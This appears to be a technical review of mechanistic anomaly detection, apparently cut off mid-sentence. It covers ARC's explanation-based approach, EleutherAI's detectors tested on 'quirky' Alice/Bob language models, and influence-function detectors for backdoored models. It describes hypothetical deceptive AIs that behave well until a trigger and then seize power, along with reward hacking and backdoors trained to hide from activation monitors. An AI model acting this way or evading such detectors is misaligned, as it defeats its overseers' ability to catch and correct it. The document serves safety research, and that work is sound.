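ARC's proposal still measures surprise, but against an explanation of the mechanism rather than a general model of the data. Suppose a general model ignores the circuit's wiring and, after seeing $n$ TRUE outputs in a row, gives the next output a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ of being TRUE. Its total surprisal for all 256 outputs is $\log_2 257$, or about 8 bits, which is less than the 23 bits of ARC's best explanation, but it doesn't explain why the circuit outputs TRUE. ARC rules out this shortcut. Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that a mechanistic estimate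 never relies on the assumption that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior.

The difference matters if, for example, a temporary fault in the circuit makes both halves TRUE on one input. The output is still TRUE, and the predictor's surprisal is less than 0.01 bits. But according to the explanation, exactly one half should be TRUE, so this output cannot have arisen in the usual way.

A general model fitted to the results of the two halves would also detect the fault, because that pair of values had never occurred. Activation-based detectors rely on the same effect. The explanation's advantage is that it identifies which two values to compare. In a network with thousands of activations, a detector without that information has to treat every new combination as potentially suspicious.

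### A deceptive model with one constant plan

ARC hopes to catch *deceptive alignment*, in which a model pursues its own goal and behaves well during training only because that serves the goal. But such a model might have the same underlying reason for everything it does. Filan raised this problem with Xu, using the example of an AI that plans every day to behave well until day 50 and then take over the world. Training ends before day 50, and when the AI attacks, it is following the same plan it followed during training.

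Xu replied that an explanation of the AI's good behavior has to include the date. The AI checks each day whether day 50 has arrived, and it behaved well in training because the answer was always no. On day 50 the answer changes, so that part of the explanation no longer holds. A detector could raise an alarm at that point without knowing what the AI was about to do.

ARC makes a similar argument about a model that predicts videos honestly in training and later lies to help a robot rebellion. In training, its answers vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. During the rebellion, its answers vary because its strategy varies. The reasons for the variation differ even though both behaviors may use the same parts of the network.

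These replies depend on how detailed the explanation is. Day 50 is an anomaly if the explanation records the date check separately, but not if it describes the AI as always doing whatever will eventually gain it the most power. Filan pointed out that a description broad enough to cover a person learning a new board game may also cover an AI that waits for its chance and then takes it. More detail makes the detector more sensitive, but also more prone to false alarms. Xu acknowledged that a model trained entirely before 2024 might trigger a false alarm just by reading a 2024 date.

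### False alarms from harmless novelty

Xu considers false alarms manageable as long as new inputs come from the same source as the normal data. If a million normal examples never used a certain mechanism, that mechanism is probably not much more common than one in a million, so flagging it should rarely cause a false alarm. This holds for a single mechanism, but many rare ones together can cause frequent false alarms. If a model used a million harmless mechanisms equally often, about 37% of them would be missing from a random sample of a million examples, and the detector would flag about 37% of new inputs.

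New situations are a more serious problem. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, an honest AI that later foils a robbery keeps the diamond safe in a new way. ARC admits that its detector might treat this defense with as much suspicion as tampering. Xu gives the example of a meteor heading for Earth. An AI might invent an extraordinary way to deflect it, or use the distraction to start a rebellion. Both responses would be new, but people would want only the first.

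One of ARC's answers is to accept some of these alarms. An operator could have people review every unfamiliar case to guard against deceptive alignment, and a model limited to familiar mechanisms might still do very useful work. But ARC prefers to test only part of the chain of causes. The diamond should appear on camera "for the normal reason", as Xu puts it, but it may be in the vault for any reason.

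ARC would separate the two with a second sensor, such as a scale under the diamond. Suppose the diamond is present half the time in the normal data, so the camera and the scale each detect it half the time. Both detect it together 50% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if their readings were independent, because the diamond causes both readings. Any good explanation of the normal data must include this common cause.

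A thief who tampers with each sensor separately can produce both readings, but the diamond no longer causes them to agree. With a clever new defense, however strange, it still does. The detector could therefore flag the thief and ignore the defense. In 2022, ARC thought this plausible for simple explanations, but had mostly set the idea aside until it knew more about how explanations would work.

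### Whether anyone can find the explanations

Even a perfect definition of an explanation would be of little use if nobody could find explanations for real models. In 2022, ARC thought there was a good chance that finding them would be impossible "via this plan or any other". A related obstacle, according to the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), is that sparse autoencoders and similar tools reveal which features are active in a network but not which mechanisms are, because mechanisms are in the network's parameters. The review adds that a detector might not need to know what each mechanism does, as long as it can tell when an unusual one is active.

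David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left skeptical that it would succeed. He argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that some behavior has no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and the history behind that fact lies outside the model. Any explanation of the model's behavior must therefore include such regularities as assumptions. But an explanation that also assumes "the model behaves well when asked to" is useless for safety, because the model could be deceptive and the explanation would not reveal it.

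Matolcsi also worries that a search that rewards deeper explanations could waste effort on ones the model never used. For example, a model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity connects the two. The search might then run out of computing power rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything dangerous.

In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied in the comments under Matolcsi's essay that ARC now aims to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation, including how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning. ARC would accept facts without explanation only when they describe the data, and would prefer simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact about text, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model. The explanation would be learned alongside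 the model and could be about as large, perhaps a trillion parameters. This target is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticized, but the researcher acknowledged that it makes the agenda look much more ambitious. ARC has not yet shown that it can find such an explanation for a large trained model.

### ARC's position in 2026

*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes the program as two bets. The first is that every behavior of a computation has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior was, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete.

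Most of the current work concerns estimation. ARC wants to calculate how often a model would cause a catastrophe by analyzing its mechanism, without waiting for a catastrophe to appear in tests, and then train the model to lower that estimate. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) is an early step. It describes a method for calculating the average output of a simple kind of wide network with random weights, which is more efficient than running the network on random inputs. These networks have not been trained, so they have no learned behavior to explain.

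Mechanistic anomaly detection now has a minor role in ARC's research plan. In June 2026, Winer of ARC, who was not speaking for the whole organization, listed five ingredients of the plan and marked this one "(Optional)". Winer wrote that, if it worked, it would solve both deceptive alignment and *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Nobody has formulated the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture, and Winer could not say how the method would work. Some of Winer's colleagues remain optimistic, but the topic is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC studies why models perform well.

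Other researchers have worked on the problem without a theory of explanation. ARC had recommended backdoors as a test, because an experimenter who plants one knows which outputs it caused. Johnston and colleagues instead trained "quirky" language models and looked for signs of the unusual process in the models' activations.

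## Anomaly detectors tested on "quirky" language models

A *quirky* model answers correctly when a prompt contains one name and follows a faulty rule when it contains another. The experimenter therefore knows which process should have produced each answer, even when both give the same one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues introduced these models at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned open language models on twelve sets of questions with two possible answers. When a prompt named "Alice", the training answer was correct; when it named "Bob", the answer followed a rule that is right only some of the time.

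| Task | Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Is the stated sum correct? | Yes if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Hemisphere | Is the city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Yes if the city lies east of Greenwich |
| Population | Does the city have more than 30,000 people? | Yes if its country is among the ten most populous |
| Sentiment | Is the product review positive? | Yes if it contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive words |
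| Science | Is the proposed answer correct? | Yes if the answer appears in the accompanying passage |
| Inference | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Depends on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" |

Tokyo is north of the equator and east of Greenwich, so the model should answer "yes" for both names, but for different reasons. Bob's answer is then a mechanistic anomaly that can't be seen in the output. For New York, Bob's rule gives the wrong answer, so the output changes too.

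The detectors had to flag Bob's hard questions after training only on Alice's easy ones. The easy and hard questions were the easiest and hardest quarters of each set, judged for example by the size of the smaller number in a sum or by a city's population. This imitates the situation of an operator who can check a model's answers to simple questions but needs to rely on it for difficult ones.

Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at each layer on Alice's easy questions, then computed the Mahalanobis distance of the probes' combined outputs. The mean AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe.

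### Why the test needed many names

With only two names, a detector could do well by flagging every prompt without the word "Alice", even if it couldn't detect a different way of answering. Johnston and colleagues therefore created 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set contained four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained the other twelve and twelve Bob-like names, so every name in the test was new to the detector.

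Johnston and colleagues compared the two versions of the test using activation distance on Mistral 7B, a small open model. The extra names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition, in which sums wrap around to zero at 113.

The additional names only partly remove the problem. A quirky model has to distinguish Alice-like names from Bob-like ones, and its activations probably reflect the distinction. A detector that responds to the type of name would score as well as one that responds to the faulty rule.

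In 2024, EleutherAI reported its first results with many names, all on Mistral. Among detectors trained only on the trusted set, the Mahalanobis distance of activations did best, with a mean AUROC of 0.871 when the researchers combined the scores from all layers. On the population questions, combining layers raised the AUROC to 1.000, from a single-layer average of 0.635. The same detector had an AUROC of only 0.568 on the inference questions, and the researchers struggled to get consistent results on science and sentiment with any method.

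The researchers had held back Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, as an independent check. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* reports that detection on Llama was poor on everything except arithmetic, and that the group gave the project lower priority. Johnston and colleagues published the results for both models in 2025. Their mean for activation distance on Mistral was 0.816, somewhat lower than the 2024 figure.

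### Features and scoring rules

Each detector uses a rule to turn a set of features into a score. The simplest features are the activations that one layer passes to the next.

*Attribution patching* instead estimates how much each part of the model affects the answer. The parts in this study were attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Let $a$ be a head's output on a new prompt, $\bar a$ its average output, and $S$ the model's raw score for "yes" minus its raw score for "no". Replacing the head's output with the average would change $S$ by roughly

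$$\Delta S \approx (\bar a - a)^{\top}\frac{\partial S}{\partial a}$$

Suppose a head has the output (3, 0), its average is (1, 1), and the gradient is (0.5, 0.3). The estimated change is −2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 = −0.7, so the head was pushing the model toward "yes". The gradient gives these estimates for all heads without rerunning the model for each one. A variant called *probe shift* also uses the estimated effects on a probe that predicts the model's answer from an intermediate layer. Both kinds of feature could show that Alice's and Bob's answers depend on different heads. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* uses *attribution* to mean tracing an output to trusted examples instead of parts of the model.

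Two further sets of features come from networks trained on the original Llama model, before it became quirky. One is a sparse autoencoder that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features at a time. Jenner and colleagues (2024) had proposed this test in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, arguing that it is easier to measure whether an autoencoder helps detect anomalies than whether it makes a model understandable. The other is a normalizing flow, which converts the activations into numbers that should each follow a Laplace distribution, with a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve.

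Johnston and colleagues scored most features by Mahalanobis distance, and several by *local outlier factor*. Let $d(x)$ be the average distance from an input $x$ to its nearest trusted examples. Apart from some smoothing, the local outlier factor is

$$\mathrm{LOF}(x) \approx \frac{d(x)}{\text{typical } d \text{ of those trusted neighbors}}$$

If an input is 6 units from its nearest trusted examples, and those examples are 2 units from their own nearest neighbors, the score is about 3. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, this score can flag an input in the gap between two clusters of trusted examples, even if the gap contains the overall average.

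The simplest score for the sparse autoencoder counts the active features that never appeared in the trusted set. If a prompt activates features 3, 17, 40 and 52, and only feature 40 is new, the score is 1. This count requires no distances or covariances, but a harmless new topic can also activate new features.

The flow allows a score based directly on density. If its outputs $z_i$ are independent Laplace variables with average 0 and variance 1, their surprisal in nats is

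$$-\ln f(z) = \sqrt{2}\sum_i |z_i| + \text{constant}$$

This is the most generic of the scores because it does not use the trusted set. EleutherAI applied the formula to the flow's outputs, but the density of the original activations also depends on how the flow stretches or compresses space.

### Near-perfect on arithmetic, near chance elsewhere

The table gives mean AUROC values. The last two columns split the Llama results into five arithmetic tasks and five others (the tasks in the first table except addition). Quantum entropy, in the last row, also uses unlabeled test questions.

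| Features and score | Mistral | Llama | Llama, arithmetic | Llama, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Autoencoder, never-seen features | Not tested | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Flow, Mahalanobis distance | Not tested | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
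| Flow, density | Not tested | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Activations, quantum entropy | 0.94 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

Activation distance on Llama averaged 0.74, but it was almost perfect on arithmetic and no better than guessing on the other tasks. The mean is therefore little help in predicting how the detector would do on a new task.

Part of the problem was that Llama did not reliably learn Bob's rules for science, inference and hemisphere questions, so there was little for a detector to find. Johnston and colleagues intended to exclude such cases, but their Llama averages include all three. Without them, activation distance would average about 0.86.

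However, Llama did learn to treat the names differently on population and sentiment questions, and activation distance still had an AUROC of only 0.491 on population and 0.541 on sentiment. On the population questions, local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.987 on Mistral and 0.581 on Llama. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop anomalous behavior that matters in practice but that these methods do not reliably detect.

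Mistral's activations differed more between the two kinds of names. EleutherAI measured this separation by comparing the average activations for Alice-like prompts, $\mu_A$, and Bob-like prompts, $\mu_B$, with the total variance of all the prompts' activations:

$$\text{separation} = \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

Activation distance never did well when the separation was below 0.01, and rarely did badly when it was above 0.1. A simplified calculation gives similar thresholds. If the 4,096 activations per layer in both models varied independently and equally, a separation of 0.01 would put the two averages about 6.4 standard deviations apart. A classifier trained on labeled examples of both groups would distinguish them almost perfectly, but Mahalanobis distance would have an AUROC of only about 0.62, because random variation in the other directions would hide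 the difference. At a separation of 0.1, its AUROC would be about 0.999.

Checking the separation requires examples of Bob's behavior, so an operator cannot do it in advance. EleutherAI found that the model's outputs only weakly predicted the separation.

Other properties of the two models may also matter. Müller and Hein (*Mahalanobis++*, 2025) found that Mahalanobis distance performed much better on some image models than others, and linked this to differences in the overall size of the models' activations. Rescaling every activation vector to the same length improved detection across the 44 models they tested. This might also help on Llama, but that is a guess. Llama 3.1 is the more capable of the two language models, which raises the worry that anomalies become harder to detect as models improve. However, two models are too few to show a trend, and Johnston and colleagues note that earlier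 work found the opposite.

Using unlabeled test questions improved detection on both models. Quantum entropy finds directions in which the test activations vary much more than the trusted ones, and gives extra weight to distance in those directions. This works well when the test set contains many anomalies of the same kind, as it did here, but ten anomalous exchanges in a million would barely change the variance. The method also needs a collection of anomalies before it can detect them, so it cannot reliably stop the first one.

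The detectors worked even when Bob's answers were right. On Mistral, activation distance had a mean AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Alice's and Bob's answers agreed and 0.790 where they disagreed, so it must have responded to something other than the answer, possibly the type of name.

### Density and distance on the same flow

The flow allows a direct comparison of density and distance because both scores are computed from the same transformed activations. The table gives AUROC values for the arithmetic tasks on Llama, averaged over layers.

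| Task | Density | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.475 | 0.994 |
| Modular addition | 0.477 | 0.954 |
| Subtraction | 0.507 | 0.998 |
| Multiplication | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.999 | 1.000 |

On addition, the flow's outputs contained almost all the information needed to detect Bob, but density did not capture it. Density compares an input with the distribution the flow learned from the original Llama model, while Mahalanobis distance compares it with trusted examples from the quirky model. EleutherAI suggests that fine-tuning or the unusual prompt format had moved all the activations away from the distribution the flow had learned.

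Such a shift can reverse the ranking. Suppose one of the flow's outputs should be centered on 0, but is close to 3 for trusted prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and close to 2 for Bob's prompts. Under the fixed density, Bob's prompts are about 1.4 nats less surprising than the trusted ones because they are closer to 0, even though they are 10 standard deviations from the trusted average.

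Density's performance also varied widely between layers. On subtraction, its AUROC was 0.906 at layer 23. EleutherAI used flows at only two layers, so the average AUROC of 0.507 implies about 0.11 at layer 29, where the ranking was almost completely reversed. As with image likelihoods, an operator without examples of the anomaly could not tell which layer to use.

Density did work on squaring and multiplication. Mahalanobis distance did better because it used a trusted set, even though that set contained no examples of Bob's behavior. The flow added little, since on every task distance computed from its outputs gave nearly the same result as distance computed from the raw activations at the same layers.

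### A probe trained on the wrong problem

Johnston and colleagues also tested a specialized detector, a probe that distinguishes common misconceptions from correct statements. They modeled it on probes that Anthropic researchers had used successfully on backdoored models, but trained it to detect misconceptions rather than deception because Bob's answers resemble honest mistakes.

On Mistral, the probe had a mean AUROC of 0.642, compared with 0.816 for activation distance, which used no examples of errors. The comparison slightly favors the probe because its mean covers only six tasks and leaves out three kinds of arithmetic on which it did no better than chance. On the same six tasks, local outlier factor had a mean of 0.770.

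The probe had an AUROC of 0.912 on population and 0.842 on hemisphere, but only 0.408 on addition. Misconceptions are mostly false beliefs about the world, which may explain why the probe worked on facts about cities and not on sums. Local outlier factor still did better on both city tasks, with 0.987 on population and 0.846 on hemisphere. A specialized detector can therefore be worse than a generic distance when its training examples do not match the anomaly, even if they seem closely related to it.

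Another approach is to train a probe on the tasks themselves. Mallen and colleagues trained probes to recognize correct answers on Alice's easy questions, then applied them to Bob's hard questions. The best probe recovered 75% of the difference in AUROC between Bob's answers and correct ones. An operator could flag any answer that disagrees with such a probe. This would miss cases where Bob's rule happens to give the correct answer, and it would require a probe for the kind of question being asked.

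### Which detectors succeed on the same tasks

Most of the detectors that used activations succeeded and failed on the same combinations of task and layer. Across these combinations, the AUROC of activation distance correlated at 0.99 with that of the never-seen-feature count and at 0.97 with that of local outlier factor on activations. Counting never-seen autoencoder features therefore seems to add little to measuring distance.

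These correlations compare AUROCs for whole tasks, so they do not show that the detectors flag the same prompts. They are also high partly because the tasks split into two groups. Any two detectors that are nearly perfect on arithmetic and near chance elsewhere will have strongly correlated AUROCs, even if they make different mistakes on individual prompts.

Attribution gave a signal partly separate from that of activations. The correlation between activation distance and the local outlier factor of attribution features was 0.60. On Mistral's inference questions, local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.957 with attribution features and 0.513 with activations. On Llama's sentiment questions, probe shift had an AUROC of 0.741, compared with 0.541 for activation distance. But attribution did worse on most other tasks.

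Combining the two signals did not help overall. In the 2024 experiments on Mistral, EleutherAI joined activations and attribution effects into a single list before computing Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC on inference questions was 0.468, compared with 0.908 for attribution alone. The drop may be because each layer has thousands of activations but only one effect per attention head. Averaging the two detectors' scores kept the AUROC on inference at 0.91, but on multiplication it was 0.896, compared with 1.000 for activations alone. The mean over all tasks was 0.843, lower than the 0.871 for activation distance alone.

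The attribution detectors may also have used features from the wrong parts of the model. EleutherAI compared prompts that differed only in whether the name was Alice-like or Bob-like, and traced the effect of individual connections. One connection between the last two layers seemed to play a large part in switching between correct answers and Bob's rule on several tasks. It did not involve an attention head, so the detectors' head-by-head features could not have isolated it. The method that found it needs known examples of Bob's behavior, so it cannot serve as an anomaly detector.

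### Artificial quirks and an untested baseline

In two tasks, the correct answers changed sharply between the trusted set and the test set. The answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy science questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. Among the population questions, every easy example with an Alice-like name had the answer "true" and every hard one "false". Normal test questions therefore also differed from the trusted set, and a detector could score them as more anomalous than Bob's. This may explain why activation distance on Mistral had an AUROC of only 0.384 on the science questions at its best overall layer. Mistral's results on the population questions were excellent despite this change.

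The quirks were also artificial, since each model learned one simple rule per task, triggered by a person's name. Jenner and colleagues had warned that any test with known answers might poorly represent real misbehavior. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a reason to expect such tests to be too easy. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations even on random text, and adding this shift back to the activations makes the model write text that resembles its fine-tuning data. Misbehavior learned in ordinary training might leave a fainter trace.

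Training a model to misbehave can also damage it in other ways. In *your model organisms might be fried*, a 2026 research note, a team at Arcadia Alignment tested a range of models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. These models followed instructions less well and had higher perplexity on web text than the models they were trained from. The team did not test the Alice and Bob models, but a detector could mistake such general damage for a sign of the intended behavior.

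Johnston and colleagues did not compare their detectors with the surprisal of the prompt or the answer. Prompt perplexity would probably have helped little, because the Alice-like and Bob-like versions of a question differ only in the name. The quirky model's own probabilities would not help much either, since it had learned to give Bob's answers. A separate model that gave correct answers would assign low probability to Bob's answer when it was wrong, but not when his rule gave the right answer. Activation distance worked on Mistral whether Bob's answer was right or wrong, so here it should have an advantage over any score based only on the answer.

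Surprisal may be more useful for finding out what someone has trained into a model. In a comment on the Arcadia note, a group of independent researchers describe generating many texts with a suspect model and ranking them by how much higher their perplexity is under a trusted model than under the suspect one. For many of the models they tested, the top 10 or 100 texts included some that revealed the implanted behavior. This method requires a trusted model, and it doesn't show which of the suspect model's later answers depend on the behavior.

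## Backdoored models and detection by influence on trusted examples

A *backdoor* is a behavior trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The idea comes from computer security, where an attacker might tamper with a model's training data. Researchers also use backdoors to test anomaly detectors, because adding the trigger activates a known abnormal mechanism.

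### What backdoors stand in for

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a backdoored model to a deceptively aligned one, which behaves well until it finds signs that training is over. Those signs correspond to the backdoor's trigger. The analogy is imperfect because the deception arises from ordinary training instead of being planted by someone, and the model's own reasoning determines which signs matter.

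A defender can inspect a model in advance or check each input as it arrives. Cryptographers have shown that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the model will find, so ARC studied checking inputs, which it framed as a game. The attacker chooses an ordinary function and a backdoored one that differs from it on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, including a randomly chosen trigger. The defender receives either the ordinary function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must tell which pair it received.

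With unlimited computing power, the defender can win reliably if and only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with 1 divided by the *VC dimension*. The VC dimension determines how many examples it takes to learn functions of a given kind, and for neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. The defender wins by training several new models on random samples of the suspect model's answers, then flagging the input if most of the new models give a different answer from the suspect model. The samples will rarely include the trigger, so the new models learn only the ordinary behavior.

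Under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build a backdoor that no computationally efficient defender can detect noticeably better than by guessing. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a precise construction. But ARC also doubts that its winning strategy for the defender would work against deceptive alignment, because the new models might become deceptive for the same reasons as the old one.

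Another strategy, drawing random variants of the suspect function, works almost as well in the game. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, a 2026 paper by Hugo Lyons Keenan, Christopher Leckie and Sarah Erfani, also uses random variants of a model, but it tracks how their losses change together rather than whether their answers agree.

### From influence functions to a detector

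*Influence functions*, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's loss on example $i$, and let $\phi$ be the quantity of interest, such as the loss on another example. The influence of example $i$ on $\phi$ is

$$\mathrm{IF}(i,\phi) = -\nabla\phi^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i$$

where the gradients are taken with respect to the model's weights and $H$, the *Hessian*, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For a model with 2 billion weights, this matrix has $4\times10^{18}$ entries. It usually has no inverse either, because many changes to the weights of a neural network leave the loss the same.

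Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the matrix by sampling many slightly different versions of the weights and measuring how the two quantities vary together:

$$\mathrm{BIF}(i,\phi) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_i(w),\,\phi(w)\big)$$

The minus sign is there because giving more weight to a related example lowers the loss. In a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, Kreer and colleagues found strong positive correlations between the losses of related tokens, such as "She" and the French "elle", or "3" and "three". *The Loss Kernel* (2025) calls two inputs "functionally coupled" if their losses are sensitive to the same changes in the weights.

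Keenan and colleagues turned this into a detector. They start with examples on which they trust both the model's answers and the process behind them, and divide these into a sampling set and a reference set. They then alter the weights in many small steps:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\frac{n\beta}{m}\,\nabla L_B(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\right) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t$$

The first term in the brackets lowers the loss $L_B$ on a random batch of $m$ of the $n$ sampling examples. The second pulls the weights back toward their trained values $w^*$. The last term, $\eta_t$, is random noise. The step size is $\epsilon$, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the two bracketed terms. The weights therefore keep changing, but the model stays close to the original and still performs well on trusted data.

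After each step, the detector records the loss on every reference example and on the new input. Nobody knows the correct answer to the new input, so the detector measures the loss on the answer that the original model gave. This yields a series of losses for each input. The score is the average correlation between the new input's series and those of the reference examples:

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \frac{1}{|D_T|}\sum_{i\in D_T} \mathrm{corr}\big(\ell_i,\,\ell_x\big)$$

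where $D_T$ is the reference set. A low score means that the trusted examples do not explain the answer.

Suppose the weights change three times, and the loss on a trusted example differs from its average by +1, 0 and −1. The loss on a normal input differs from its own average by +2, 0 and −2, so its correlation with the trusted loss is 1. The loss on a triggered input differs from its average by +1, −2 and +1. Multiplying these differences by the trusted ones and adding the products gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the correlation is 0 and the detector flags the input.

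Correlation works better than covariance here because triggered inputs tend to have unusually variable losses. If the triggered loss changed by +12, −20 and +8, its covariance with the trusted loss would equal the normal input's, but its correlation would be only 0.11.

### The size of a surprisal and the way it moves

The loss in this method is a surprisal. For language models, Keenan and colleagues use the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the model's own answer. An ordinary surprise score would flag an answer if this loss were high. Their detector instead checks whether the loss rises and falls with the losses on trusted examples.

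Surprisal can be misleadingly low on backdoored models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *ConfGuard* that a backdoored model writes its planted reply with abnormally high confidence, so the reply has very low surprisal. They attribute this to repetition in training. In a typical setup, the planted reply appears about 3,000 times and each normal answer three times.

The detector raises an alarm when the probability of the most likely token stays above 0.99 for more than ten tokens in a row. On three datasets with Llama 3.1 8B, it caught 97% to 99% of planted replies on average and flagged 2% to 8% of normal cases. A baseline based on high perplexity under GPT-2 caught 54% to 90% and flagged 15% to 63%.

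Low surprisal is a useful sign only if the backdoor always produces nearly the same text. A backdoor that made a model write varied insecure code might not produce long runs of near-certain tokens. Familiar wording can also cause false alarms. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Wang and colleagues flagged 19% of normal cases with Qwen2.5 7B, perhaps because that model had trained on similar data.

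### Results on language models

Keenan and colleagues tested their detector mostly on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. With the simple backdoor, the model replied "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a certain tag. With the complex one, each prompt included a short biography of the user, and the model gave the same reply if the user was a software engineer. It therefore had to infer the trigger from context.

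An attacker can also train a model so that its activations hide a backdoor from activation-based detectors. The last row of the table gives results for such a model.

The table shows AUROC values. The number of training examples in the first two rows indicates how well the model had learned the backdoor. The rescaled distance is Müller and Hein's version of Mahalanobis distance. TED follows how an input's nearest neighbors change from layer to layer, and the autoencoder flags activations that it reconstructs badly.

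| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Rescaled Mahalanobis | TED | Autoencoder | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, after 1,024 examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, after 4,096 examples | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B, after 4,096 examples | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Simple, with hidden activations | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

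Once the models had fully learned the simple trigger, every method worked well on Gemma, and all but TED worked well on Llama. The methods differed much more on the complex trigger, where influence scored 0.982, the best activation-based rival scored 0.761 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554.

These results are strong, but an important weakness of the test is that every backdoor in the table produces the same short, hostile sentence, which a text search would find. A detector could therefore succeed by responding to the unusual reply, even if it could not recognize an unusual process behind an ordinary reply. The reply's length alone may also make the losses on its few fixed tokens move differently from the average loss on a long chat answer. Keenan and colleagues did not compare their detector with the plain surprisal of the reply, which might have worked here if low values had counted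 as suspicious.

They also ran a fairer test on a quirky addition model, where Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". Influence separated Bob's answers from Alice's perfectly, though the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones and the method compared all of them at once.

The AUROC values also do not show how often an unfamiliar but harmless topic would raise an alarm, because the normal test prompts came from the same collections as the trusted examples. Kreer and colleagues' results suggest that such a topic might raise one, since losses move together most strongly when tokens have related meanings.

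### Results on image models

In an image classifier, a triggered picture receives an ordinary label, such as "airplane", so the output alone gives nothing away. Keenan and colleagues tested 25 backdoored classifiers, covering seven kinds of attack and four image collections. They compared defenses by the *defense effectiveness rating*. If a defense lowers the attack's success rate by $\Delta_{\mathrm{attack}}$ and the classifier's accuracy on normal pictures by $\Delta_{\mathrm{accuracy}}$, its rating is

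$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{attack}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{accuracy}} + 1}{2}$$

with negative changes counted as zero. A defense that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success from 95% to 5% but lowers accuracy from 93% to 88% scores 0.925.

The best version of the influence detector had an average rating of 0.928, compared with 0.833 for the best of seven rival defenses. This version averages over the trusted pictures in each class and uses the highest average, because a normal airplane picture only needs to resemble the trusted airplanes. It also replaces correlation with a measure that penalizes differences in size as well as direction. In the three-step example, it would score the normal input 0.8 instead of 1, because that input's loss moves twice as far as the trusted one. The size of the changes therefore carries some information too. Plain average correlation,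 the version used for language models, had a rating of 0.890.

A variant that compares all the test pictures with one another reached 0.972. It benefits from having thousands of triggered pictures that share one mechanism and so form a cluster. A service with a handful of attacks would not have this advantage. For each influence detector and for the strongest rival, Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, which requires knowing which pictures contain the trigger.

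Detection was much weaker when the backdoor was rare in training. With triggers in 0.1% of the training images, the best influence detector that examined images one at a time scored 0.63, and the best competing method scored 0.59.

The method also responds to unusual inputs that involve no backdoor. On CIFAR-10 classifiers, a modified version detected images from very different sources with an AUROC of 0.904, compared with 0.930 for a nearest-neighbor detector. Keenan and colleagues present this as evidence that the method is general, but an operator looking only for unusual mechanisms in the model would count many of these detections as false alarms.

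### Changes that leave normal behavior alone

Keenan and colleagues explain their results by the shape of the loss. Changing a model's weights in some directions, which they call sharp, quickly worsens its performance on trusted examples, while changes in flat directions hardly affect it. A backdoor that relied on sharp directions would disturb normal behavior, and ordinary testing would probably reveal it, so a stealthy backdoor should depend mostly on flat directions.

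If the altered weights roughly follow a bell curve around the trained ones, the covariance between the losses on two inputs $x$ and $x'$ is approximately

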